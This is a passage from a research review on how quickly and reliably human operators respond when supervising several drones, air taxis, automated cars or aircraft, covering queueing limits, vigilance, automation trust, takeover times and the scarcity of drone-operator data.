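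| Tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

When two alerts sounded at the same time, the aircraft that was not on the map got its first command 11 to 13 seconds after the other aircraft did. A pilot needed about that long to handle a single alert, so pilots evidently dealt with one conflict and then turned to the next, as the queueing model predicts. Some did not know about the other conflict until its alert became urgent and sounded again. They asked for sounds that would make it clearer when two aircraft were in trouble.

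Pilots kept the required distance in 99 per cent of the conflicts. They failed in none of 86 conflicts when they supervised one aircraft, one of 90 when they supervised three and two of 89 when they supervised five. Only one of these failures was due to a late response. There were too few failures to show whether the risk rises with the number of aircraft. The pilots also had reason to stay alert, because each session had six conflicts in 40 minutes.

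Performance fell far more on tasks without an alarm. Pilots had to watch a timer to know when an aircraft had circled long enough, and with five aircraft they were more than three minutes late on average. No sound marked the end of a conflict either, so aircraft kept flying in the wrong direction while their pilots attended to others. An alarm can shorten the time before the operator knows a task is waiting, though it cannot stop a queue from forming.

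The benefit of extra aircraft also shrank, from about 3.2 completed tasks per additional aircraft when going from one to three, to 1.7 when going from three to five. The pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage. Around 70 per cent would have accepted automatic avoidance for the most urgent threats.

In an Oregon State University simulation, each pilot supervised four large firefighting aircraft while taking radio instructions from the person coordinating the air operation. According to the university's *Drones for disaster response* (2025), the pilots managed all four successfully even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from different directions. The university's account does not include response times.

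NASA's Langley Research Center has also studied the limit, according to the magazine Aerospace America. Operators who saw still pictures of a control station for ten vehicles worried that the amount of information would weaken their attention. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten vehicles "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display.

A consultant who heard the presentation understood this to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. The evidence for such a limit is weak. The researchers flew five drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. In later simulations with several aircraft per person, operators said they could concentrate on only one problem at a time. Their comments are opinions about displays and don't measure how performance changed between four vehicles and five. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers,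 told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

### When the number changes during a mission

Most experiments keep the number of vehicles constant throughout a session, but in practice an operator may lose drones to faults or take over a colleague's. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether such changes matter in themselves. They showed 34 volunteers seven-second videos of a moving swarm from which one drone disappeared. The volunteers had to report the missing drone's colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

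Sixteen volunteers saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time. They tended to rate their workload higher after a small decrease than after seeing another swarm of the same size, and the same or lower after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues suggest that effort from the harder task lingers, and that gradual growth gives people time to adjust. The effects on workload were modest, and accuracy hardly changed.

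The other 18 volunteers saw larger jumps in swarm size, in swarms of 8 to 24 drones. They identified the missing drone less accurately when the swarm had grown by eight than when its size had stayed the same, and more accurately when it had shrunk by eight. The pattern was much the same for changes of more than eight drones. Several volunteers described sudden increases as stressful or said they had panicked.

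An operator who can handle twelve drones after building up to that number may therefore do worse when a colleague hands over eight of them at once. The experiment measured only how well people spotted a missing drone, which software could do for them, and not how quickly they responded. In a real handover, the operator would also have to learn what each new drone was doing, which would probably make a sudden increase harder.

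### Air taxis and drone wingmen

Some companies have chosen a ratio of aircraft to supervisors before publishing evidence that it is safe. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, announced in July 2026 that it had completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor on the ground oversaw three aircraft (Wisk, 2026). The aircraft flew between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area among conventional traffic, and air traffic controllers spoke to the supervisor using their usual procedures. The scenarios included routine flights and emergencies.

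Wisk and NASA recorded how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks took, how well supervisors understood the situation and how hard they felt they were working. These measurements are suitable for judging whether one person can supervise three aircraft. Wisk says in its announcement that the simulation substantiated this ratio, but it gives none of the results. Readers cannot check the claim without knowing how long the slowest responses took or what happened when two aircraft needed help at the same time.

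Cost is one reason for assigning three aircraft to each supervisor. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reported that Wisk considers this ratio essential to making air taxis affordable. NASA's reasons for studying remote supervision are broader and include growing demand for air cargo and a limited supply of pilots (Ryan, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, 2026).

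The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that fly alongside them. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's acquisition branch, warned at a conference that the load on operators was already overwhelming. He said connecting all the sensors would "risk drowning people in the data" unless the Air Force made the pilot's decisions much simpler. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) noted that proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

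Cropsey did not present measurements, but the capacity formula shows why his concern is plausible. A fighter pilot's own aircraft has a very short neglect time, so the drones get only the attention left over. In combat, several drones are also likely to need decisions at once, because the same enemy action can affect them all, and some of those decisions are about whether to kill someone.

### Why delivery drones allow much higher ratios

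Delivery drones need far less from the person supervising them. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied six pilots employed by the delivery company Wing. In a simulation of deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth, each pilot supervised an average of about 27 or 31 drones in the air during a first one-hour session, and about 76 during a second. Light aircraft passed through the area, and near the end the weather became unsuitable for flying.

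The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. On their scale of 0 to 100, overload begins at 60, and no pilot's overall workload reached it. They also built a model to predict the workload, and it gave much higher values. In this model, the workload of watching n drones is

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here a is the workload of watching one drone, and r, set at 0.5, determines how fast the workload grows. Under this formula, going from 30 drones to 76 raises this workload by only 17 per cent, because people can scan a large group more efficiently than they can check each member separately. Even so, the full model predicted average workloads of 78 for 30 drones and 92 for 76 drones, both well into overload.

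The model was too pessimistic mainly because the pilots had so little to do for individual drones. The system assigns orders and flies the deliveries by itself, and a pilot can do little more than stop further departures or order drones to land immediately. Pilots very rarely order a landing, and the researchers left that command out so they could study monitoring and first reactions with less variation. The pilots spent most of their time watching the display of crewed aircraft, and that work depends on how many of those aircraft pass through, not on how many drones are flying. They even used their controls less with 76 drones than with about 30, an average of 206 times per session compared with 263.

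The capacity formula does not fit such a system because it is meant for independent vehicles that each need separate attention. A Wing pilot can stop all departures with one decision, but one missed problem can affect the whole fleet.

In the simulation, a line of text on the weather display changed to report strong winds, and the pilots were supposed to stop departures. Their answers to questions during the first session suggest that four of the six had not done so about two minutes later, and that three still had not after more than five and a half minutes. The pilots knew roughly when the weather report would change. Most reacted in time in the second session, probably because they had learned what to expect.

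A study of six pilots is too small to "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse, as Adams and colleagues wrote that theirs did. All six had the larger number of drones in their second session, so practice could have hidden a harmful effect, and the study did not compare how fast they responded. It does show that one person can supervise 76 drones without being overloaded if the drones can operate on their own.

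The same research group had earlier run field trials in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, notes that the supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Julie Adams told DroneDJ, a news site, that this lasted "just for a few minutes at a time" and that the supervisor completed the missions.

A ratio of vehicles to operators therefore means little unless we also know how often each vehicle needs help and how soon the help must come. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 100 delivery drones needs help once in ten flying hours, for a minute and a half. Together they produce ten requests an hour and keep the operator busy a quarter of the time. An operator with four combat drones, each needing a 30-second decision after every two minutes on its own, would be much busier, working 80 per cent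 of the time if no drone had to wait.

The operator would still be busy when about one request in four arrived, and the drone might then wait a minute or more. A drone holding a safe position can wait that long, but one 30 seconds from a collision cannot. A high ratio of vehicles to operators is safe only if the vehicles can handle urgent problems themselves and leave the operator those that can wait. An air taxi might need help as rarely as a delivery drone, but a delay could kill its passengers, and it cannot simply stop in mid-air and land in the nearest field.

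Several operators can shorten the waits by sharing a fleet. NASA slides on small-drone delivery give an initial goal of one operator for four drones and a long-term goal of four operators for 400. If four operators share 400 drones like those in the example above, each is still busy a quarter of the time. But the chance that a request finds all four busy is about one in fifty, compared with one in four for a single operator with 100 drones. This assumes that any operator can take over any drone at once and that requests arrive independently. If a storm made a hundred drones need help at the same time, most would have to wait, however the operators divided the work.

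## Taking over from automation after a period of watching

In the wildfire simulation by Dulchinos and colleagues, most pilots without a software assistant missed a failing battery, although they rated their workload as low. Unlike someone steering a vehicle by hand, a person supervising automation can look away for minutes without consequence. When something goes wrong, the supervisor may notice it late and must then work out what the vehicle has been doing before choosing a response. If the system has worked well for hours, the supervisor may also be slow to suspect a fault.

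### Attention over a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for occasional signals. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, measured it in 22 US soldiers who watched a map in a drone simulator for two periods of two hours each. The soldiers pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. Their mean response time rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes of a period to 1.21 in the next 15 and 1.28 in the 15 after that, when it began to level off.

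A quarter of a second makes little difference to a response that lasts tens of seconds, but the loss of accuracy was more serious. In the quieter of the two periods, with four events a minute, the share of correct responses fell from about 92 per cent to roughly 80 per cent within 45 minutes, so failures more than doubled. With 19 events a minute, accuracy did not decline significantly in the first session, but it fell in a second session on another day. Response times did not change significantly in that second session, so the evidence for slowing is less consistent. Half of the soldiers in that session had a bright light or an extra task that might have kept them alert.

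Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 131 psychology students a more complicated job. Each student supervised four simulated drones for two hours, with about two tasks a minute. In the hardest task, the student looked at a picture of tanks and had 20 seconds to accept or overrule the software's advice on whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape. The advice was right 60 per cent of the time for about half the students and 86.7 per cent for the others.

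With the less reliable software, accuracy on this task held steady for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At the lowest point, the drop in accuracy had an effect size of 1.99, where 0.8 counts as large. The drop was smaller with the more reliable software. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which the researchers think prompted a final effort. An operator on a watch with no set end would not have that cue.

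After the first 45 minutes, the students also let more pictures expire without opening them. Wohleber and colleagues did not report response times, but each expired picture means that a student responded too late or not at all.

Two tasks a minute is still busy compared with many real missions. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the system needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours in a mock control room, where they could read, eat, use their phones or talk to one another. They were distracted almost half the time, and found it harder to concentrate on the task as the hours passed.

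Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent below the winner, because he kept switching his attention back to the vehicles. Reaction times to system-generated events generally decreased over the four hours, so the experiment does not support the idea that boredom slows every response.

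Regular glances limit how long a problem can go unnoticed. Suppose an operator looks at the screen every 90 seconds and recognises any problem immediately. A problem that begins at a random moment will go unnoticed for 45 seconds on average and never more than 90. That may be quick enough for a drone that needs a new area to search, but not for one that will meet another aircraft within a minute.

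### Trust in the automation

Automation that rarely fails gives people little reason to check it, a problem known as complacency. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021) reviewed research on complacency in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* because satellite operators often spend whole shifts on routine checks. A complacent operator may not realise that the automation has made an error, or may respond late. The review draws on accidents and experiments in several industries, but it does not establish how many seconds complacency adds to response time.

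Wohleber and colleagues examined whether people rely more on automation as they tire, by counting how often the students accepted the software's advice. As expected, students accepted it much more often when it was more reliable. But in the tank task, acceptance fell over the two hours, although the researchers had expected fatigue to increase it. At first the students agreed with the software more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. The researchers suggest that weighing up the advice felt like an extra task, so tired students increasingly ignored it.

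The students had regular evidence that the software could be wrong. Each received about 60 tank pictures, so even the more reliable version made around eight mistakes in two hours. An operator whose automation fails once in a hundred hours might trust it much more. The experiment cannot show how long that operator would take to suspect a fault.

### Drivers who take back control

Researchers have timed takeovers far more often in automated cars than in drones. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At higher levels, the driver may read or use a phone until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound, vibration or message on a display. Takeover time runs from this request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

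*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These times had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a talk about the results, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that some drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions with a longer average also tended to have a wider spread between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82.

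Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, mostly those with a collision no more than 8 seconds away, 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between being able to act quickly and having a reason to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking the wheel.

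The longest average takeover time, 19.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 9.3, came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that takeovers without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a study by Eriksson and Stanton. Some drivers could therefore be unprepared even if the car gave them half a minute's notice before handing over control at the end of a motorway.

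Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of what causes delay.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
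| Second takeover compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipated requests and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is a reason for caution with all of the averages, because participants who take over several times in an hour are likely to be faster than a driver who has not had to take over in months.

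In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted, such effects multiply. The model gives an average of 2.15 seconds for a driver who is watching a screen with free hands when an audible request comes in an urgent situation. Low urgency multiplies this time by 1.59, a device in the hand by 1.26, and other road users whom the driver must take into account by 1.20:

2.15 × 1.59 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 5.2 seconds

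So even with this unfavourable combination, the predicted average is only about five seconds. Partial automation instead lowers the estimate, from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds in the urgent case, probably in part because the driver is already supposed to be watching the road.

### First action and regained understanding

Besides the takeover time, researchers measure when the driver first looks away from another task, when the eyes reach the road, and when the hands reach the wheel. None of these four times shows when the driver has understood the situation. A driver can put a hand on the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road, and a startled driver may brake before knowing why.

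In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over. This may explain why holding a device delays the first action much more than looking at a screen does. A drone operator at a desk usually has the controls within reach, so understanding the situation probably accounts for a larger share of the delay.

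Reviews of takeover experiments roughly show how much longer understanding takes. According to Eriksson and Stanton, drivers given 7 seconds to take over first acted after about 3 seconds on average. Yet Radlmayr and Bengler concluded from eleven studies that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, and Walch and colleagues considered 10 seconds adequate. The driver needs the seconds after the first action to look around, choose a manoeuvre and complete it.

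In the studies that Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed, drivers who were given more time to take over did so more slowly but also better. A slower takeover can therefore be a good sign. A car maker that rewarded drivers for the fastest first action might encourage them to steer before they had looked.

Wang and Zhou studied what happens after drivers take over from partial automation on real roads. They collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or followed another car. In most of these, the driver took over without being asked. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off, usually by a fraction of a second.

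In 2,031 cases, the car was still catching up with the one in front when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the safety margin by the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. The median time until the danger eased was 2.1 seconds, but in about a quarter of the cases it had not eased after five seconds.

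The margin can shrink even while the driver is braking. If b is the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s × b / c²

Time to collision begins to rise only when the braking deceleration b exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 6 seconds, and b must exceed 0.83 metres per second squared. If the driver brakes more gently, the time to collision keeps falling at first.

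The time to collision was already falling, and nobody knows what would have happened if the automation had stayed on, so the 78.5 per cent does not mean that drivers made these situations worse. The drivers also chose when to take over, so most were presumably paying attention. But the result shows why the first action is a poor point to stop timing.

### Airline pilots and collision warnings

Airline pilots also spend long periods watching an autopilot, and the time they have to respond to a traffic warning depends on the action it requires. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against a mid-air collision. When it instructs pilots to climb or descend, procedures require them to act within 5 seconds, though in practice they may sometimes be slower. This requirement is realistic only because the equipment has already chosen the manoeuvre.

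NASA has also tested software that lets pilots keep their distance from other traffic without a controller. Designers of these self-separation tools generally assume that pilots take several tens of seconds to respond. In *Human in the Loop Simulation Measures of Pilot Response Delay*, Consiglio, Wilson and colleagues timed 48 airline pilots as they used such a tool in heavy simulated traffic. An early alert appeared 6 to 10 minutes before the aircraft would come too close. In a few cases, the software detected the conflict late and gave an urgent alert straight away.

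The pilot first asked the software for a solution, then compared the routes it offered and loaded one into the flight computer, and finally reviewed that route before activating it.

| Step | Early alert (230 conflicts) | Urgent alert (12 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| From the alert to asking for a solution | 15.4 s | 7.7 s |
| From seeing the routes to loading one | 9.9 s | 7.9 s |
| From loading the route to activating it | 7.2 s | 5.1 s |
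| Sum of the three averages | 32.5 s | 20.6 s |

The sums leave out the time the software needed to calculate the routes. They also cover only conflicts that pilots solved this way, not those in which they made a quicker manoeuvre through the autopilot panel.

Urgency halved the first delay but cut the time taken to choose a route by only a fifth. Consiglio and colleagues suggest that some pilots who got an early alert waited to see whether the other aircraft would solve the conflict or the alert would prove false. Pilots can easily cut this waiting short, but there is a limit to how fast they can compare two routes. Twelve conflicts are too few to be sure of the pattern.

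The pilots had instructions to respond without delay, but no time limit. One pilot's average for the first step was 84 seconds, although the median was 12.5. With more than six minutes' warning, even 84 seconds left plenty of time. In an earlier computer simulation with delays of 5 to 240 seconds, the system performed worse only when extreme delays coincided with extreme traffic.

### Alarms in control rooms

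An alarm in a control room may show only that a measurement is outside its limits. The operator has to find the cause before choosing a remedy, and one fault can set off many alarms. More than 100 went off early in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Heinrich and colleagues report that before a 1994 explosion at a Texaco refinery in Wales, operators had 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

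Nobody can diagnose a fault by judging alarms at that rate. The controllers timed by Cardosi and colleagues took 17.7 seconds on average to judge a single proposed manoeuvre. At the same pace, a refinery operator would have judged 37 of the 275 alarms before the explosion. Priorities would have helped little, since 87 per cent of the alarms had a high priority, whereas a guideline from an engineering users' association recommends 5 per cent.

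Satellite control rooms avoid much of this time pressure by automating the urgent step. When a component fails, most spacecraft can switch to a spare automatically and continue working. The operators first check that the switch has succeeded and the spacecraft is safe, then look for the cause. If they had to make the switch themselves, their delay could interrupt the service. Automatic switching gives them time to diagnose the fault, provided that it works.

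### From following a command to diagnosing a fault

The times below range from under a second to well over a minute, and they rise roughly with how much the person has to work out.

| What the person must do | People and source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at a clear stop signal | Drivers studied by de Winter and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues | Red stop sign | Braking | mean 0.87 s |
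| Press one of two keys | Soldiers, Kelley and colleagues | Event on the map | Key press | means 1.04 to 1.28 s |
| Take over a car in an urgent situation | Drivers, Zhang and colleagues | Request or critical event | First action | 2.25 s, average of means |
| Follow a collision-avoidance instruction | Airline pilots, Consiglio and colleagues | Instruction | Pilot acts | 5 s expected |
| Judge one proposed manoeuvre | Controllers, Cardosi and colleagues | Proposal appears | First word of approval | mean 17.7 s |
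| Choose and activate a route | Airline pilots, Consiglio and colleagues | Alert | Route active, excluding calculation | 20.6 s (urgent) and 32.5 s (early) |
| Work out a manoeuvre and enter it | Drone pilots, Fern and colleagues | Alert | Final command sent | means 34 and 42 s |
| Discover a battery fault without an assistant | Drone pilots, Dulchinos and colleagues | Fault begins | First action | mean 78 s, for the 2 of 10 who acted |

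The type of task accounts for more of this range than tiredness or urgency. The soldiers' responses slowed by about a quarter during the first 45 minutes. Drivers took about three quarters longer on average to take over when urgency was low, and the airline pilots took just over half as long again to respond when the alert came early. But working out and entering a manoeuvre took about 15 times as long as the first action in an urgent car takeover.

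Part of that difference arises because the driver's time ends at the first touch of the brake, before the manoeuvre is complete. A fairer comparison times drone pilots only until they begin to enter a command. Even then, they took 19 seconds on average to respond to a traffic alert, against at most 7.63 seconds for carrying out a controller's instruction, although the pilots who had to deal with alerts were also busier.

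The time available also complicates the comparison. Designers usually allow more time for complicated tasks, and people use some of the extra time. The drivers with the 60-second countdown only had to take back control, yet on average they took longer than controllers needed to judge a manoeuvre. A slow response to a simple task may therefore only reflect how much time was available.

Discovering a fault differs from the other tasks because the operator may never respond. A designer who allowed 78 seconds, or several minutes, would still have no evidence that most operators would notice the fault in time.

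## Why drone operators' times are scarce and whether controllers' times can stand in

The 78-second average for discovering the battery fault comes from two people. By comparison, the research on car takeovers covers 4,556 drivers, and the Swedish study of airline pilots covers more than 800,000 clearances. With so few measurements of drone operators, designers may want to use air traffic controllers' response times instead. Whether that is safe depends on which part of the response they are estimating.

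### What researchers lacked and what they have measured since

In the early 2010s, Vu and colleagues wanted to know how long a delay controllers would accept from drone pilots. They found several studies of communication delays with crewed aircraft. Smith, for example, used recordings from facilities near airports and found that exchanges took 5.2 to 8.6 seconds, depending on the manoeuvre. Vu and colleagues wrote that there was "no analogous body of research" for unmanned aircraft, and they could cite little more than the small experiment by Shively and colleagues.

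A drone can lose the connection through which its operator commands or monitors it, a failure called a lost link. It may then follow a route programmed in advance while the controller keeps other aircraft out of its way. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues wrote in a 2020 FAA report, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, that the time controllers need for this "has not been studied".

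They measured part of it with ten working controllers in a simulation of high-altitude traffic. The controllers had to enter the drone's new route in their computer once they received it. When they got the route on paper, they made their first entry after 43 seconds on average and their last correction after 110. When it appeared automatically on their display, the averages were 58 and 63 seconds. When the drone's pilot read it out over the radio, they were 105 and 228. The clock started when the controller received the route, one or four minutes after the drone had signalled the lost link, so the times do not measure how soon a controller would have noticed the signal or moved another aircraft.

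Other simulations have timed drone pilots as they followed a controller's instruction, avoided traffic or looked after several aircraft. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) timed 1,075 radio exchanges in which twelve private pilots, each managing four or twelve simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay, asked controllers for clearances. An exchange took 14.6 seconds on average with four aircraft and 13.6 with twelve. The pilots didn't slow down with the larger fleet, but they rated their workload near the top of the scale, and they often used a wrong call sign or frequency with either fleet size. Timing started when the pilot pressed the button to speak, so the times leave out how long an aircraft had waited for its call.

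All these times come from simulations, and none of the studies tested how soon an operator notices an unannounced fault after hours without incident. In July 2025, one aim of NASA's working group on flights in which a few people manage many aircraft was still to identify gaps in knowledge, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025).

### Why measurements of drone operators are hard to get

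A control station can record every click but not the moment when its operator realises that something is wrong. Krauth and colleagues met the same difficulty with controllers. Brain recordings may not solve it. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* describes an experiment by Peiris and colleagues in which specialists examined recordings of controllers' brain activity during a test of alertness and found only 6 of 101 lapses of attention.

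Many researchers therefore measure what operators know instead of how soon they know it. In the evaluation of *FleetScape*, researchers froze the task and asked pilots questions such as how many drones were likely to stop within the next minute. In *NASA Study*, Chancey and Politowicz (2024) designed an experiment in which people watch recordings of several vehicles, deal with interruptions and answer questions about the situation. Both methods can show that someone has lost track of events, but the second cannot measure response times because participants cannot send commands to the vehicles in a recording.

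Serious problems are also rare and come at unpredictable moments. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives this as the reason why researchers do not usually measure reaction times in the field as events happen. Slow responses are the most important for safety, and estimating them takes many events. If the responses are independent, the chance that the slowest of n responses exceeds the true 95th percentile is

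1 − 0.95^n

This chance first reaches 95 per cent when n is 59. If a drone needed urgent help once in 200 flying hours, researchers would have to wait 11,800 hours for 59 cases. For the 99th percentile, they would need 299 cases and almost 60,000 hours. The faults and the control station would also have to stay much the same throughout.

Drones do little routine flying from which to collect such cases. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a study of lost links in air cargo, notes that no drone operation had become a routine, seamless part of US air traffic. Small drones had to stay below 400 feet, and large military ones flew under special permission. US rules for small drones also forbid one person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU*. By November 2024, only five US operators had certificates to deliver packages with small teams managing many drones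 beyond their sight, and only in limited areas.

Even the times that exist are hard to combine, because control stations and tasks differ so much. Vu and colleagues used a simulator that did not represent any particular drone, and the aircraft responded the instant the pilot entered a command. Fern and colleagues tested pilots on a simulated Reaper, and changing the display alone shifted their average time to a final command by 8 seconds. According to Aptima, a US Army official told the working group that soldiers operate drones from various places and through different interfaces. Michael Politowicz of NASA told Aerospace America that "looking at one type of operation doesn't necessarily equate to another".

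Controllers are much easier to compare. US en route centres widely use the same computer system, so Thompson and colleagues could recruit controllers from across the country and seat them at familiar displays. The controllers mainly had to learn the airspace, which the researchers had simplified to shorten the training.

Outsiders can also observe controllers at work, because controllers talk to pilots on open radio frequencies and airliners broadcast their positions. This made the study by Krauth and colleagues possible, though they also needed a region where the law allows researchers to record air traffic radio. A drone operator's clicks and keystrokes, by contrast, stay in the logs of a company or an armed force.

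Those organisations have little reason to publish their logs. Wisk gave no response times in its announcement about supervising three aircraft, and it declined to tell the journalist Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated at a time or per day. The military can be secretive even about published research. The Defense Intelligence Agency marked its review "For Official Use Only", although the review mostly summarises articles from scientific journals.

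By the time a study appears, the operator's job may have changed. Saephan and Sadler's 2025 analysis used radio calls from September 2022. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes drones controlled through a language model. Each step the model performs typically takes between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, with no upper limit, so a human safety pilot holds a switch that bypasses the model and acts directly on the autopilot. The supervisor of such a system has to judge whether the model has interpreted an order correctly. Measuring how long pilots take to type a heading is of little use for estimating how long that judgment takes.

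Many experiments also use substitutes for working drone operators, including students, university staff and helicopter pilots. The twelve pilots in the air-taxi study averaged 5,019 hours flying crewed aircraft. Only three held a certificate for small drones, and they averaged 28 hours of remote flying. Long radio experience may have made the twelve quicker than typical drone supervisors, while the unfamiliar job may have made them slower. It is impossible to tell from their results alone which effect was larger.

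Even real operators may not respond in a simulator as they do at work. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) compared train drivers in both settings. On one drive, their mean reaction time was 4.5 seconds in the simulator and 11.7 seconds in reality. On another, the means were 3.7 and 3.5 seconds. Only three drivers took part in the real drives, so the large difference on the first may be due to chance. But an error of that size would be serious when a drone has 20 seconds left.

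### Borrowing from air traffic control for a fleet of spacecraft

The Defense Intelligence Agency's review, known as DIRD 34, asks how many unmanned spacecraft one astronaut could control on a future journey to the outer solar system. Some craft might shield the crew from radiation, while others scouted for approaching objects or mined minerals. The author, whose name the agency blacked out, had no measurements of this job and found no peer-reviewed article on piloting several spacecraft remotely in the major journals of the previous 30 years.

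The author therefore turned to research on air traffic controllers and on people who control several drones or missiles. A controller, like the astronaut, has to remember what each vehicle is, where it is and where it is going. Controllers call this mental overview "the picture". The author derived three limits on how many spacecraft a person could control from these two fields.

| Limit | Task | Main evidence |
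|---|---|---|
| 16 craft | Choosing destinations | An experiment by Cummings on redirecting cruise missiles in flight, which agreed with earlier work on air traffic control |
| 7 craft | Moderately complex piloting or missions | The drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, with wait times included |
| 4 craft | Complex tasks with different kinds of craft | Drone simulations by Ruff, and estimates that people can hold three to five separate items in working memory |

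Although the review devotes its longest chapter to controllers, its limits come mainly from experiments with missiles and drones. Air traffic control research supported the limit of 16 and provided several methods of measuring workload. The data on controllers could even suggest a lower limit. Brookings and colleagues had eight Air Force controllers handle 6, 12 or 18 simulated aircraft in 15 minutes. The review's author concluded that even mild complexity affected performance with as few as six aircraft, although such controllers regularly track up to ten.

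The limit of 16 applies to an operator who needs a complete picture of every vehicle. Delivery pilots later supervised 76 drones without overload, which is consistent with that limit because they rarely had to think about individual drones.

The author recognised that busy controllers can hand over traffic to a colleague, whereas in a spacecraft "no room full of colleagues exists to take up the slack". The author therefore left out models of how controllers work as a group. But the review draws on data from controllers on duty at Lyon airport, whose workload may have depended partly on having colleagues nearby.

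It also overlooks the pilots when it describes a controller as responsible for "many fully-autonomous aircraft". The aircraft may look autonomous from the control room, but pilots keep them flying, deal with faults and can question an instruction. An unmanned spacecraft has nobody aboard to do this. The limits may therefore be too high if the craft often fail, or too low if their automation is better than anything available in 2010, when the most recent works in the review appeared.

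The review turns one of the borrowed findings into a general rule on little evidence. In an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, twelve student pilots kept a crosshair inside a box while an alarm warned them of other aircraft. They checked the traffic less carefully when the alarm was right more than about 80 per cent of the time. The review concludes that alerts need a false-alarm rate of 20 to 25 per cent to keep people from relying on them too much. That rate may be a reasonable compromise for students who hear many alarms in one session, but it's a weak basis for designing spacecraft alarms.

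Above all, the review estimates how many vehicles a person can supervise, not how quickly they respond. An astronaut might keep track of seven spacecraft and still need a minute to help one that will collide in 30 seconds. A designer could not tell from these limits alone whether the astronaut would respond in time.

### How far the two jobs are alike

Controllers and drone operators both watch moving vehicles on a screen, get warnings from a computer and send instructions to aircraft from a distance. Their measured times are similar when they do similar tasks. Controllers averaged 17.7 seconds to judge a proposed manoeuvre. Drone pilots with one aircraft averaged 12.1 seconds from a traffic alert to their first command in one simulation, and 19 seconds to begin entering a command in another.

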